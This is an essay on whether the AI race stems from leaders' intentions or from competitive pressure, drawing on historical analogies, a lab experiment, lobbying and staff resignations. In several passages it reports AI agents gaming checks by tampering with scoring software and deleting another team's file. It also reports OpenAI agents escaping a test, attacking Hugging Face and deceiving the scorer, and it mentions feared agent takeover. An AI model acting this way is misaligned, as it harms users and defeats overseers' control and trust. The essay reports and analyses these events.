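The greatest difference is that people can leave an AI company and criticise it. French-Owen left and published a friendly account, while the colleague whose warning Hubinger endorsed resigned and raised the alarm in public. Employees can also push back from inside, as Google employees did over the company's military work. Until 2024, though, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists reported them.

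Formal checks on the leaders of AI companies are stronger too. By 1938, in Kershaw's view, no institution or individual in Germany could restrain Hitler. AI companies have boards, and they answer to courts, regulators and, in some cases, public shareholders. These checks do not always work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the employees were openly fighting to keep a leader they wanted, and many also had a financial reason to do so because they held shares. Neither motive depended on guessing what he wanted.

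AI leaders are also much more present than Hitler was. French-Owen found OpenAI's executives "heavily involved" and regularly saw them join discussions on the company's messaging system. An engineer who wonders what Altman wants can often ask him. That weakens the case that staff act on guesses about what their leaders want, although a chief executive's passing comment in a chat can set people to work on something nobody has formally decided to do.

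Many of the decisions that matter most in the race are explicit orders. In 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", in a message that appears in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his "code red", Altman told people which projects to postpone. Amodei also ordered the pause in November 2026, and any employee who had been working towards a faster release would have misjudged what he wanted.

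## Evidence that separates intentions from competitive pressure

A company may release a model too early because its head wants to win or because its rivals leave it no time, and the release looks the same either way. The counterfactual test therefore needs real cases in which a leader changed or a rival disappeared. A comparison of several leaders under the same pressure can help too. The two explanations predict different results:

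| Case | If leaders' intentions matter most | If competitive pressure matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader faces the same rivals | Conduct changes with the leader | Conduct stays the same, or the new leader soon goes |
| The rival disappears and the leader stays | The hurry continues | The hurry ends |
| Several leaders face the same pressure | They behave differently | They behave alike |

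Historical cases rarely involve only one change. A new leader often arrives with a new government or budget, and a rival can drop out without anyone noticing. The third comparison has another weakness in that leaders may behave alike because they want the same thing. If investors prefer founders who are determined to win, competition affects who becomes a leader as well as how leaders act.

Expert opinion can't replace these comparisons. In the late 2025 survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, "competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts rated a description that already included the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so they were judging how bad that effect would be, not whether it exists. The list did not include leaders' ambition as a separate risk. Some of the paper's many co-authors were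 on the panel, and the co-authors include Han and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both study AI races. The survey is good evidence that specialists worry about competition, but it does not test whether they are right.

### A race in the laboratory

The closest thing to a controlled test is the experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in randomly matched pairs. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The rules were:

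1. In every round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time.
2. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earn more points straight away.
3. After the fifth round, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
4. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, they split the prize.
5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

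Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by their choice among six coin-toss gambles, to predict how often they made unsafe moves.

The payoffs may explain why the first one failed. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, each player could expect to earn the following:

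| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who makes none | Unsafe moves people actually made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points | 56% |

At the highest risk level, two players who always play unsafely do terribly. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat someone who always plays safely, and in a nine-round game that move carries at most a 10% risk of a setback. The temptation to make it is almost as strong when the overall risk level is 90% as when it is 10%.

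People played less safely in the 10% group, but this is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers added the group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for differences like this, the maximum risk had no clear effect.

They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. The coefficient was about 0.6, which nearly doubles the odds and would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%. Attitudes to risk again had no predictive value. Players were paired at random, so the pattern could not have come from reckless people choosing one another.

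However, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient was only 0.28 and just missed statistical significance. The researchers also warn that every choice depends on the whole history of a game, so their figures do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made players more cautious only when both players had just played safe, and even that effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

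Players' first moves are the best evidence in the data of what they wanted or expected before the game, because they chose these moves before seeing the opponent do anything. Players who opened with an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later, although later unsafe moves were more strongly linked to the opponent's behaviour. An unsafe first move may reflect a desire to win, but it may also reflect what the player expected from a stranger.

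The experiment supports the idea that rivals draw each other into taking risks. It does not show that competition itself causes the risk-taking, because every player had a rival. Testing that would have required some players to develop the technology alone for the same prize. The experiment also provides little evidence about intentions, since the coin-toss gambles measured players' attitudes to risk but not how badly they wanted to beat someone. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the AI race would hurt everybody.

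In a game with identical rules and a small cash prize, people chose the safe move about 42% of the time, even though the rules rewarded at least some unsafe play at every level of risk. The pressure did not make everyone behave alike, and most of the variation in their choices remained unexplained.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

The American-led Manhattan Project lost its expected rival, Germany, before it finished building the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists, including the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb so they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans.

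Germany had given up trying to build a bomb during the war long before the Allies found out, so for more than two years the Manhattan Project was racing against a rival that had largely stopped. Joseph Rotblat, a scientist on the project, learned this towards the end of 1944 and resigned. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he explains that he had already been unhappy with the work and had stayed only because the Germans might find a shortcut. American authorities nearly prevented him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a summary of an interview with him in the online archive Digital Commonwealth. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

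Rotblat's behaviour fits the competitive explanation almost perfectly, because he joined the project when he believed there was a rival and left when he stopped believing it. The behaviour of the project as a whole does not fit that explanation. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan.

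Rotblat later wrote that his colleagues had most often stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. A third group agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Curiosity was the scientists' own motive, while the war and the threat to their careers were part of their situation.

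The project's leaders had other reasons to continue. Rotblat said he had heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The government was also spending about $2 billion on the bomb, and officials worried about what Congress would say if they had nothing to show for it.

When one rival disappeared, other enemies and sunk costs became the reasons to continue. This is evidence that a race can continue after its original reason is gone, but it doesn't show that the leaders would have built a bomb in a peaceful world. American AI companies often justify their speed by pointing to China. If China dropped out, they would still be competing with one another and have enormous computing bills to pay.

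### Soviet biological weapons after the treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States then destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty to ban such weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began secretly expanding its own programme on a huge scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has undertaken.

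*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) examines three conditions that led to the program's expansion. Soviet leaders perceived threats from abroad, the state had its own process for acquiring new weapons, and Soviet biology had fallen behind. Biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the country "played the military card" to get support for it. They resemble the people in Kershaw's account who worked towards Hitler indirectly, furthering a policy for reasons of their own.

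The Soviet germ warfare programme looks like a strong case of an arms programme that grew without a rival, but Soviet leaders may have believed they still had one. American intelligence had fed them false reports, partly through a Soviet general spying for the Americans, that the United States was secretly continuing its own work. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of this belief. The missile gap was another false belief about a rival that had real effects.

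Historians can't easily learn more because the Soviet files are still secret. Most of what they know comes from people who worked in the programme's civilian branch, and even that branch's managers weren't senior enough to know why the leadership made its decisions.

The programme is more useful as evidence about the effect of changing leaders. It continued under Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev, which suggests it did not depend on the wishes of any one of them. Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992. But Yeltsin came to power as the Soviet state and its economy collapsed, so his order is weak evidence of what a new leader could have done in an intact system. Zilinskas thinks parts of the programme continue in Russia.

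Nixon's decision is better evidence that leaders can choose. He gave up biological weapons while his main rival still had them, partly because his advisers thought they added little for a country that had nuclear weapons. Rivalry alone cannot explain why two superpowers facing each other with the same technology made opposite decisions within about three years. The leaders' personalities cannot fully explain it either, since American biologists were ahead and didn't need a weapons programme to obtain modern methods.

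The atomic bomb and Soviet germ weapons programmes, which both kept going, are also a biased sample. People remember them because of what they became, and would pay much less attention to a project that stopped when its rival did.

### A cautious replacement at OpenAI

A frontier company once put someone in charge who openly wanted AI development to slow down. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it appointed as interim chief executive Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2.

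He lasted about three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave credible. This matches the prediction that cautious leaders soon lose their positions under strong competitive pressure.

However, Shear had no time to change anything, and he supported Altman's return. The staff might also have accepted a slower pace from a leader they trusted, as Anthropic's employees apparently did when Amodei paused its general releases in November 2026. The OpenAI episode shows that a board cannot easily impose a new leader on a company whose employees can all leave. It is much weaker evidence about whether an established leader could slow the company down.

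### Companies under similar pressure

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell similar products to many of the same customers. If competition largely determined how careful they were, their models should have similar safety records.

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat. Its test covers 25 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary job to do but could also find a shortcut, for instance by tampering with the software that scores its work. In an example given by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's report:

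| Company | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The differences between companies are large, so market pressure evidently leaves them considerable freedom to act differently. Their leaders' values can't be the only cause of these differences, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% under the same chief executive, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok. Even two Gemini 4 models released in the same month differ by more than a factor of two.

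Training methods are a more likely cause of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says that training techniques "substantially" shape it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Leaders influence those techniques through the time and money they allow, but engineers choose most details.

The institute's own tests also found a much smaller gap between companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, published by The Next Web, reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These tests used older models and different tasks, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they suggest that a ranking of companies can change quickly.

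Safety performance also changes with the type of risk. Gray Swan tested how well models resist hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models came first, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, as 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports. This result would be odd if Google's leaders were simply careless about safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four companies' safeguards against misuse and found a spread of more than a hundredfold.

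The companies are not under exactly the same pressure either. In most models of the race, a company that is behind has more reason to hurry, which could partly explain Grok's score. OpenAI had a special reason to reduce cheating, because in July 2026 its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to deceive the test's scoring system. OpenAI then paused some of its work on new models. Its leaders and rivals were the same as before, so the incident probably caused the change.

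A bigger problem is that even a leader who cared only about profit would try to stop the company's agents from cheating, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or falsely reports that it finished a job. To learn about leaders' intentions, researchers would need to compare precautions that cost money and win no customers, such as delaying a release or studying how to control future systems. Companies publish far less about those.

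### Calls to slow down, and what companies lobby for

Leaders who blame competition have good reason to support rules that also bind their rivals if they are hurrying mainly because of those rivals, but they have reason to oppose such rules if they mainly want speed.

In September 2026, several people inside the leading companies called for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. He published this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning Hubinger endorsed, said Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

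Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* compared these calls with the companies' lobbying. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies had long told the public one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Bores is a leading critic of the industry, so he is not a neutral witness. A political group that Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, helps to fund also campaigned against him when he ran for Congress, which is another reason to doubt his neutrality but also evidence of how Brockman spends his money.

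In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After securing amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it although it would have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed the bill.

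All three companies faced the same bill and many of the same competitors, and they took different positions. This is better evidence than the cheating rates that their leaders want different things, because senior people deliberately decide how a company lobbies. But support for a law can be as self-interested as opposition. In 2024 xAI was trying to catch up, and a rule that slowed the leading companies might have helped it.

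OpenAI's opposition to audits has innocent explanations too. A state law does not bind Chinese companies, and a badly written audit could reveal trade secrets without making anyone safer. People within a company may also disagree, and Pachocki does not run OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that this policy did not exist yet. Such reports would be useful, but an audit might find a problem before it causes an incident.

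At the time, a company leader could also publicly ask Washington to slow everyone down with little risk that it would agree. In the same week, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A company's response to a specific bill that might pass is therefore better evidence than its leaders' general statements about the race. OpenAI has repeatedly opposed rules that would also have restrained its American rivals, so its conduct fits the competitive explanation less well than its leaders' words do.

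The best test would be how companies respond to a proposed binding limit on every serious competitor, such as an enforceable version of the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026. If a company lobbied against it, pressure from its rivals would be a poor explanation, because the limit would bind them too.

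## Whether competitive pressure excuses those who race

Even if competition explains why a company released a model too early, somebody may still deserve blame for it. Historians of Nazi Germany had a similar dispute, because some suspected that structural explanations were also excuses. Only their reasoning about pressure and responsibility is useful here, not their verdicts on Nazi officials.

### The moral charge against structural history

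Bracher aimed his 1976 moral complaint at both Marxists and "realists". He said the realists expected a new era of research to begin once historians stopped asking about guilt. He feared a new wave of "trivialization or even apologetics" (Bessel's translation).

Ulrich Herbert, Dan Diner and Nicolas Berg later made the related charge that structural accounts replace responsibility with abstractions. In 2003 Berg argued that German historians who had grown up under the Nazis wrote in a sober, impersonal style partly to avoid the question of guilt. Broszat, for example, had joined the Nazi party at 17. Berg's point is fair as it applies to Broszat's life, but Broszat's argument about autumn 1941 depends on the documents, so Browning was right to use documents to answer it.

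Mommsen turned the charge against accounts centred on Hitler, which he thought were more convenient because they excused the civil servants, officers and businessmen without whom the regime could not have carried out its murders.

Mason replied that condemning is not explaining. He accused the intentionalists of retreating to the methods of Jacob Burckhardt, a nineteenth-century Swiss historian who, in Mason's view, thought the historian's task was to "hate, to love and to warn" but hardly ever to explain. Mason was right that moral outrage cannot explain why mass murder began in 1941 and not in 1938.

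But an explanation can also leave out the people who acted. A historian who wrote only that the ghettos were overcrowded and short of food would be repeating the excuse in Höppner's memorandum of July 1941. The historian can avoid this by saying who crowded people into the ghettos and who withheld the food, and the explanation is still structural.

Bessel believes that this moral charge was the real core of the 1979 dispute. He also shows that people on different sides have used it. In the 1980s left-wing writers turned it against the conservative historian Ernst Nolte, who had complained of a German past that would not pass away. It came up again in 1996 with Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, which a German newspaper editor described as "not a report but a judgment". Because people on so many sides can use the charge, it is poor evidence for any one explanation.

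### Cause, blame and choice

What caused an outcome, who is to blame for it and who could have acted otherwise are separate questions. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) treats them separately. In July 1942 a battalion of German reserve policemen received orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. Their commander said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen of the battalion's nearly 500 men did.

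Browning explains the killing largely by the men's situation, including pressure to conform, deference to authority and concern for their careers. But he does not accept the excuse that anyone in their place would have done the same, because some of the men refused. "Explaining is not excusing," he writes in the preface. The situation explains very well what nearly all the men did, but any of them could have refused.

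Pressure can still reduce blame. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law from 1962, excuses people who give in to a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, unless they recklessly put themselves in that position. A chief executive who fears falling behind Google faces no threat of force, and a founder chose to enter the race.

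Outside the courts, people usually make allowances for lesser pressures. An engineer who could lose a job and a work visa by refusing an instruction has a better excuse than the executive who gave it, partly because the executive controls many of the conditions the engineer cannot change.

A company that says its rivals leave it no choice but to race has a weaker excuse if it lobbies against rules that would bind those rivals too, as OpenAI has done with compulsory audits. But companies do face some real obstacles to holding back together. Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies that agreed to do so would currently risk breaking antitrust law.

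### "If I do not build it, someone worse will"

People in the AI race often offer a justification instead of an excuse. Someone who makes an excuse admits that the act was wrong but says that it was hard to avoid. Someone who says "If I do not build it, someone worse will" is claiming that building it was right. The argument has three premises:

1. If I do not build it, someone else certainly will.
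2. That person's AI would be more dangerous than mine.
3. My joining does not speed up the race or make the others less careful.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose a founder's AI would carry a 6% risk of catastrophe and a replacement's would carry 10%. If there is only a 50% chance that a replacement would appear, the risk without the founder is 5%, so the founder makes the world more dangerous. The founder makes it safer only if the chance of a replacement is above 60%. If the founder were only slightly more careful than the replacement, with a 9% risk, a replacement would have to be nearly certain, with a chance above 90%. Delay also matters, because a replacement who arrives five years later gives safety researchers five more years.

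The second premise conflicts with the claim that competition leaves nobody any choice. If every company has to cut the same corners, a replacement would behave much like the founder, and little would be gained by the founder getting there first. Competitive pressure is less of an excuse if the founder's values make a difference, because the founder then has some choice. A founder can consistently say that rivals dictate the pace of development and not the quality of testing, but is then responsible for the testing.

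The third premise is the weakest for founders, because a new company usually joins the race without removing anyone from it. Suppose the founder with the 6% risk has an even chance of beating the rival with the 10% risk, and that only the winner's AI matters. If the rival stays as careful as before, the overall risk falls from 10% to 8%. But the rival may hurry because it now has competition. If its risk rises above 14%, the founder has increased the overall risk, despite being the safer of the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the race as additional competitors, so this calculation applies to them.

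An employee who is one engineer among thousands may think that leaving would change nothing. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

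Similarly, if 1,000 engineers each bring a model's release forward by an hour, nobody notices any one engineer's contribution, but the model arrives about six weeks earlier. Glover's point does not settle cases where another engineer would do the same work just as fast. Glover, who judged acts largely by their consequences, took that possibility seriously.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit considered acts that make no difference to the outcome. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. If neither gunman had fired, the victim would have lived. By the same reasoning, companies that race each other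 can share the blame for a disaster that no single company could have prevented.

Parfit's answer works against founders who say they make no difference, but much less well against those who say they make the race safer, because neither gunman in his example fired to make the other's shot less deadly.

Bernard Williams described a closer case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in research on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the work with more zeal. Williams denied that George should obviously accept, arguing that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

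That is a good reason to think that nobody is obliged to join an AI company to restrain it. It is a weaker reason to condemn those who do join, because if their presence lowers the chance of human extinction, their refusal would put everyone else at greater risk. Whether someone is right to join then depends on whether the second and third premises are true of that person and job.

### Those who left and those who stayed

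In 2026 several employees of frontier companies decided that they could no longer justify their work. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He resigned on 8 September after three years of research on training AI models at the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

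Amodei did not dispute most of this. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and reports that he then published a plan to keep building. They apparently disagreed less about the danger than about how they should respond to it.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton accepts that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, but still calls AI a "technology that we are choosing to build".

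David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October. He criticized how the company worked more than anyone's motives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that OpenAI is not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection stop a single mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

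Robinson's criticism is structural, but it does not excuse OpenAI. People who run a company can add layers of protection, so the lack of them is partly their responsibility even if every employee means well.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published an open letter calling on safety-minded employees to leave frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He admitted that he had once minimised the risks himself so that he could keep doing work he loved. He granted that the heads of AI companies face real constraints from shareholders and rivals. But he rejected both the argument that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, arguing that no country or company was ready to build it safely.

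This does not fully answer the replaceability argument, because one unprepared company can still be more dangerous than another. Bengio's stronger argument relies on leaders' own statements. He recalls that Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Leaders who say this in public cannot easily claim later that competition left them no choice.

Bengio also had a stake in the answer. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and wrote that groups like it lacked time and "people like you". His stake does not make the advice wrong, and the jobs at these groups strengthen it, because employees who leave can continue to work on safety there.

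The case for staying is that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, which Bengio acknowledges. They can also help stop a launch. In the week Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI canceled the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Employees had to run those tests, and if the most worried ones all left, their replacements might be easier to satisfy. Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and publicly supported much of what Coxon had said, and their support carried more weight because they still worked there.

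The choice therefore depends a good deal on the job. The third premise is hard to defend for a researcher who makes models more capable, because that work directly speeds up the race. It is easier to defend for a safety researcher, although safety work can also help a company release its next model sooner. Bengio's advice is most doubtful for the people he gave it to, because employees who put safety first are the ones a company most needs to keep.

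Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many of his former colleagues had accepted "that the whole race is happening" and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. That may be sensible for each of them, but the race continues partly because thousands of people make the same decision. Employees can also act together without resigning. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of several frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI.

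### California's case against OpenAI

Courts have to assign responsibility even when the defendant was under pressure. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If that is right, OpenAI was legally reckless.

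The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

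OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Benton gives this reply some support, suggesting that Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. If so, Anthropic may deserve more blame than it has received, but that would not reduce OpenAI's.

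American judges have rejected a similar defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held the owners liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The California suit rests on different laws, but the same reasoning applies to an industry in which every company tests dangerous models too casually.

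OpenAI's conduct after the attack also weakens any claim that competition had left it no choice. It said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. Its rivals were still racing, so these measures were evidently within its power. They may have been harder to justify before the attack, which gave OpenAI more to lose from carelessness. Courts also generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them.

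California named two OpenAI organisations as defendants, along with up to 100 others it has yet to identify, but not Altman. This lets the state hold the company responsible without first deciding which of its people was at fault. Florida, by contrast, had sued both OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* quotes the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, as saying that they had "chosen the AI race" over children's safety. Uthmeier treated taking part in the race as a choice for which Altman should answer.

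## What each explanation recommends doing

Each explanation of the race suggests different remedies. If the cause is a few leaders who want too badly to win, changing their minds or giving someone the power to overrule them might help. If the cause is competition between companies, a more cautious leader would achieve little alone, and rules that bind every company would help more.

### Persuading and constraining leaders

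Persuasion has had some success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. People had been calling for a pause since 2023, so events probably moved him more than arguments did.

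His change of mind had practical effects. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Unlike the pause in general releases, these steps slow development itself.

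But Amodei also wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading company persuaded to slow down alone could therefore delay by only weeks without losing its lead. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

Founders can also create a body that can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board kept control after the company took on investors. Not For Private Gain, an open letter defending that arrangement, quotes Brockman as saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to build it. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, and did so in 2023.

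### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. Sutskever had sent other directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The public learned little of this at the time. The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI* reports that *The New Yorker* was still uncovering secret memos about the dismissal in 2026.

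| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17th | The board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim head. Brockman resigned |
| 19th | Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board chose Shear to replace Murati |
| 20th | Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part |
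| 21st | OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a largely new board |

The board had the legal power to choose OpenAI's leader but little control over what the company needed to operate. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had committed about $13 billion. Fortune (2023) had reported in January that the deal would effectively give Microsoft control until OpenAI repaid the investment. Employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

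If OpenAI's employees had all moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the work there under Altman, and the board would have controlled an almost empty company. Replacing the leader would then have moved the project without slowing it.

The directors also made mistakes that another board could avoid. They gave staff no persuasive reason to support them, did not prepare Microsoft, and had no lasting successor ready. The episode shows that controlling the top post was not enough, but a better-prepared board might have succeeded. It is also an imperfect test of caution, because the directors' public complaint was about honesty.

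Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, as did Jan Leike, who had co-led a team with him on controlling superintelligence. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to new products. Altman and Brockman answered that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

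The power to stop a release may work better than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Employees are much less likely to resign together over a delayed model than over a dismissed founder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions that let a safety committee stop a release. The committee could still fail if its members defer to the chief executive or learn about problems only from the people they oversee.

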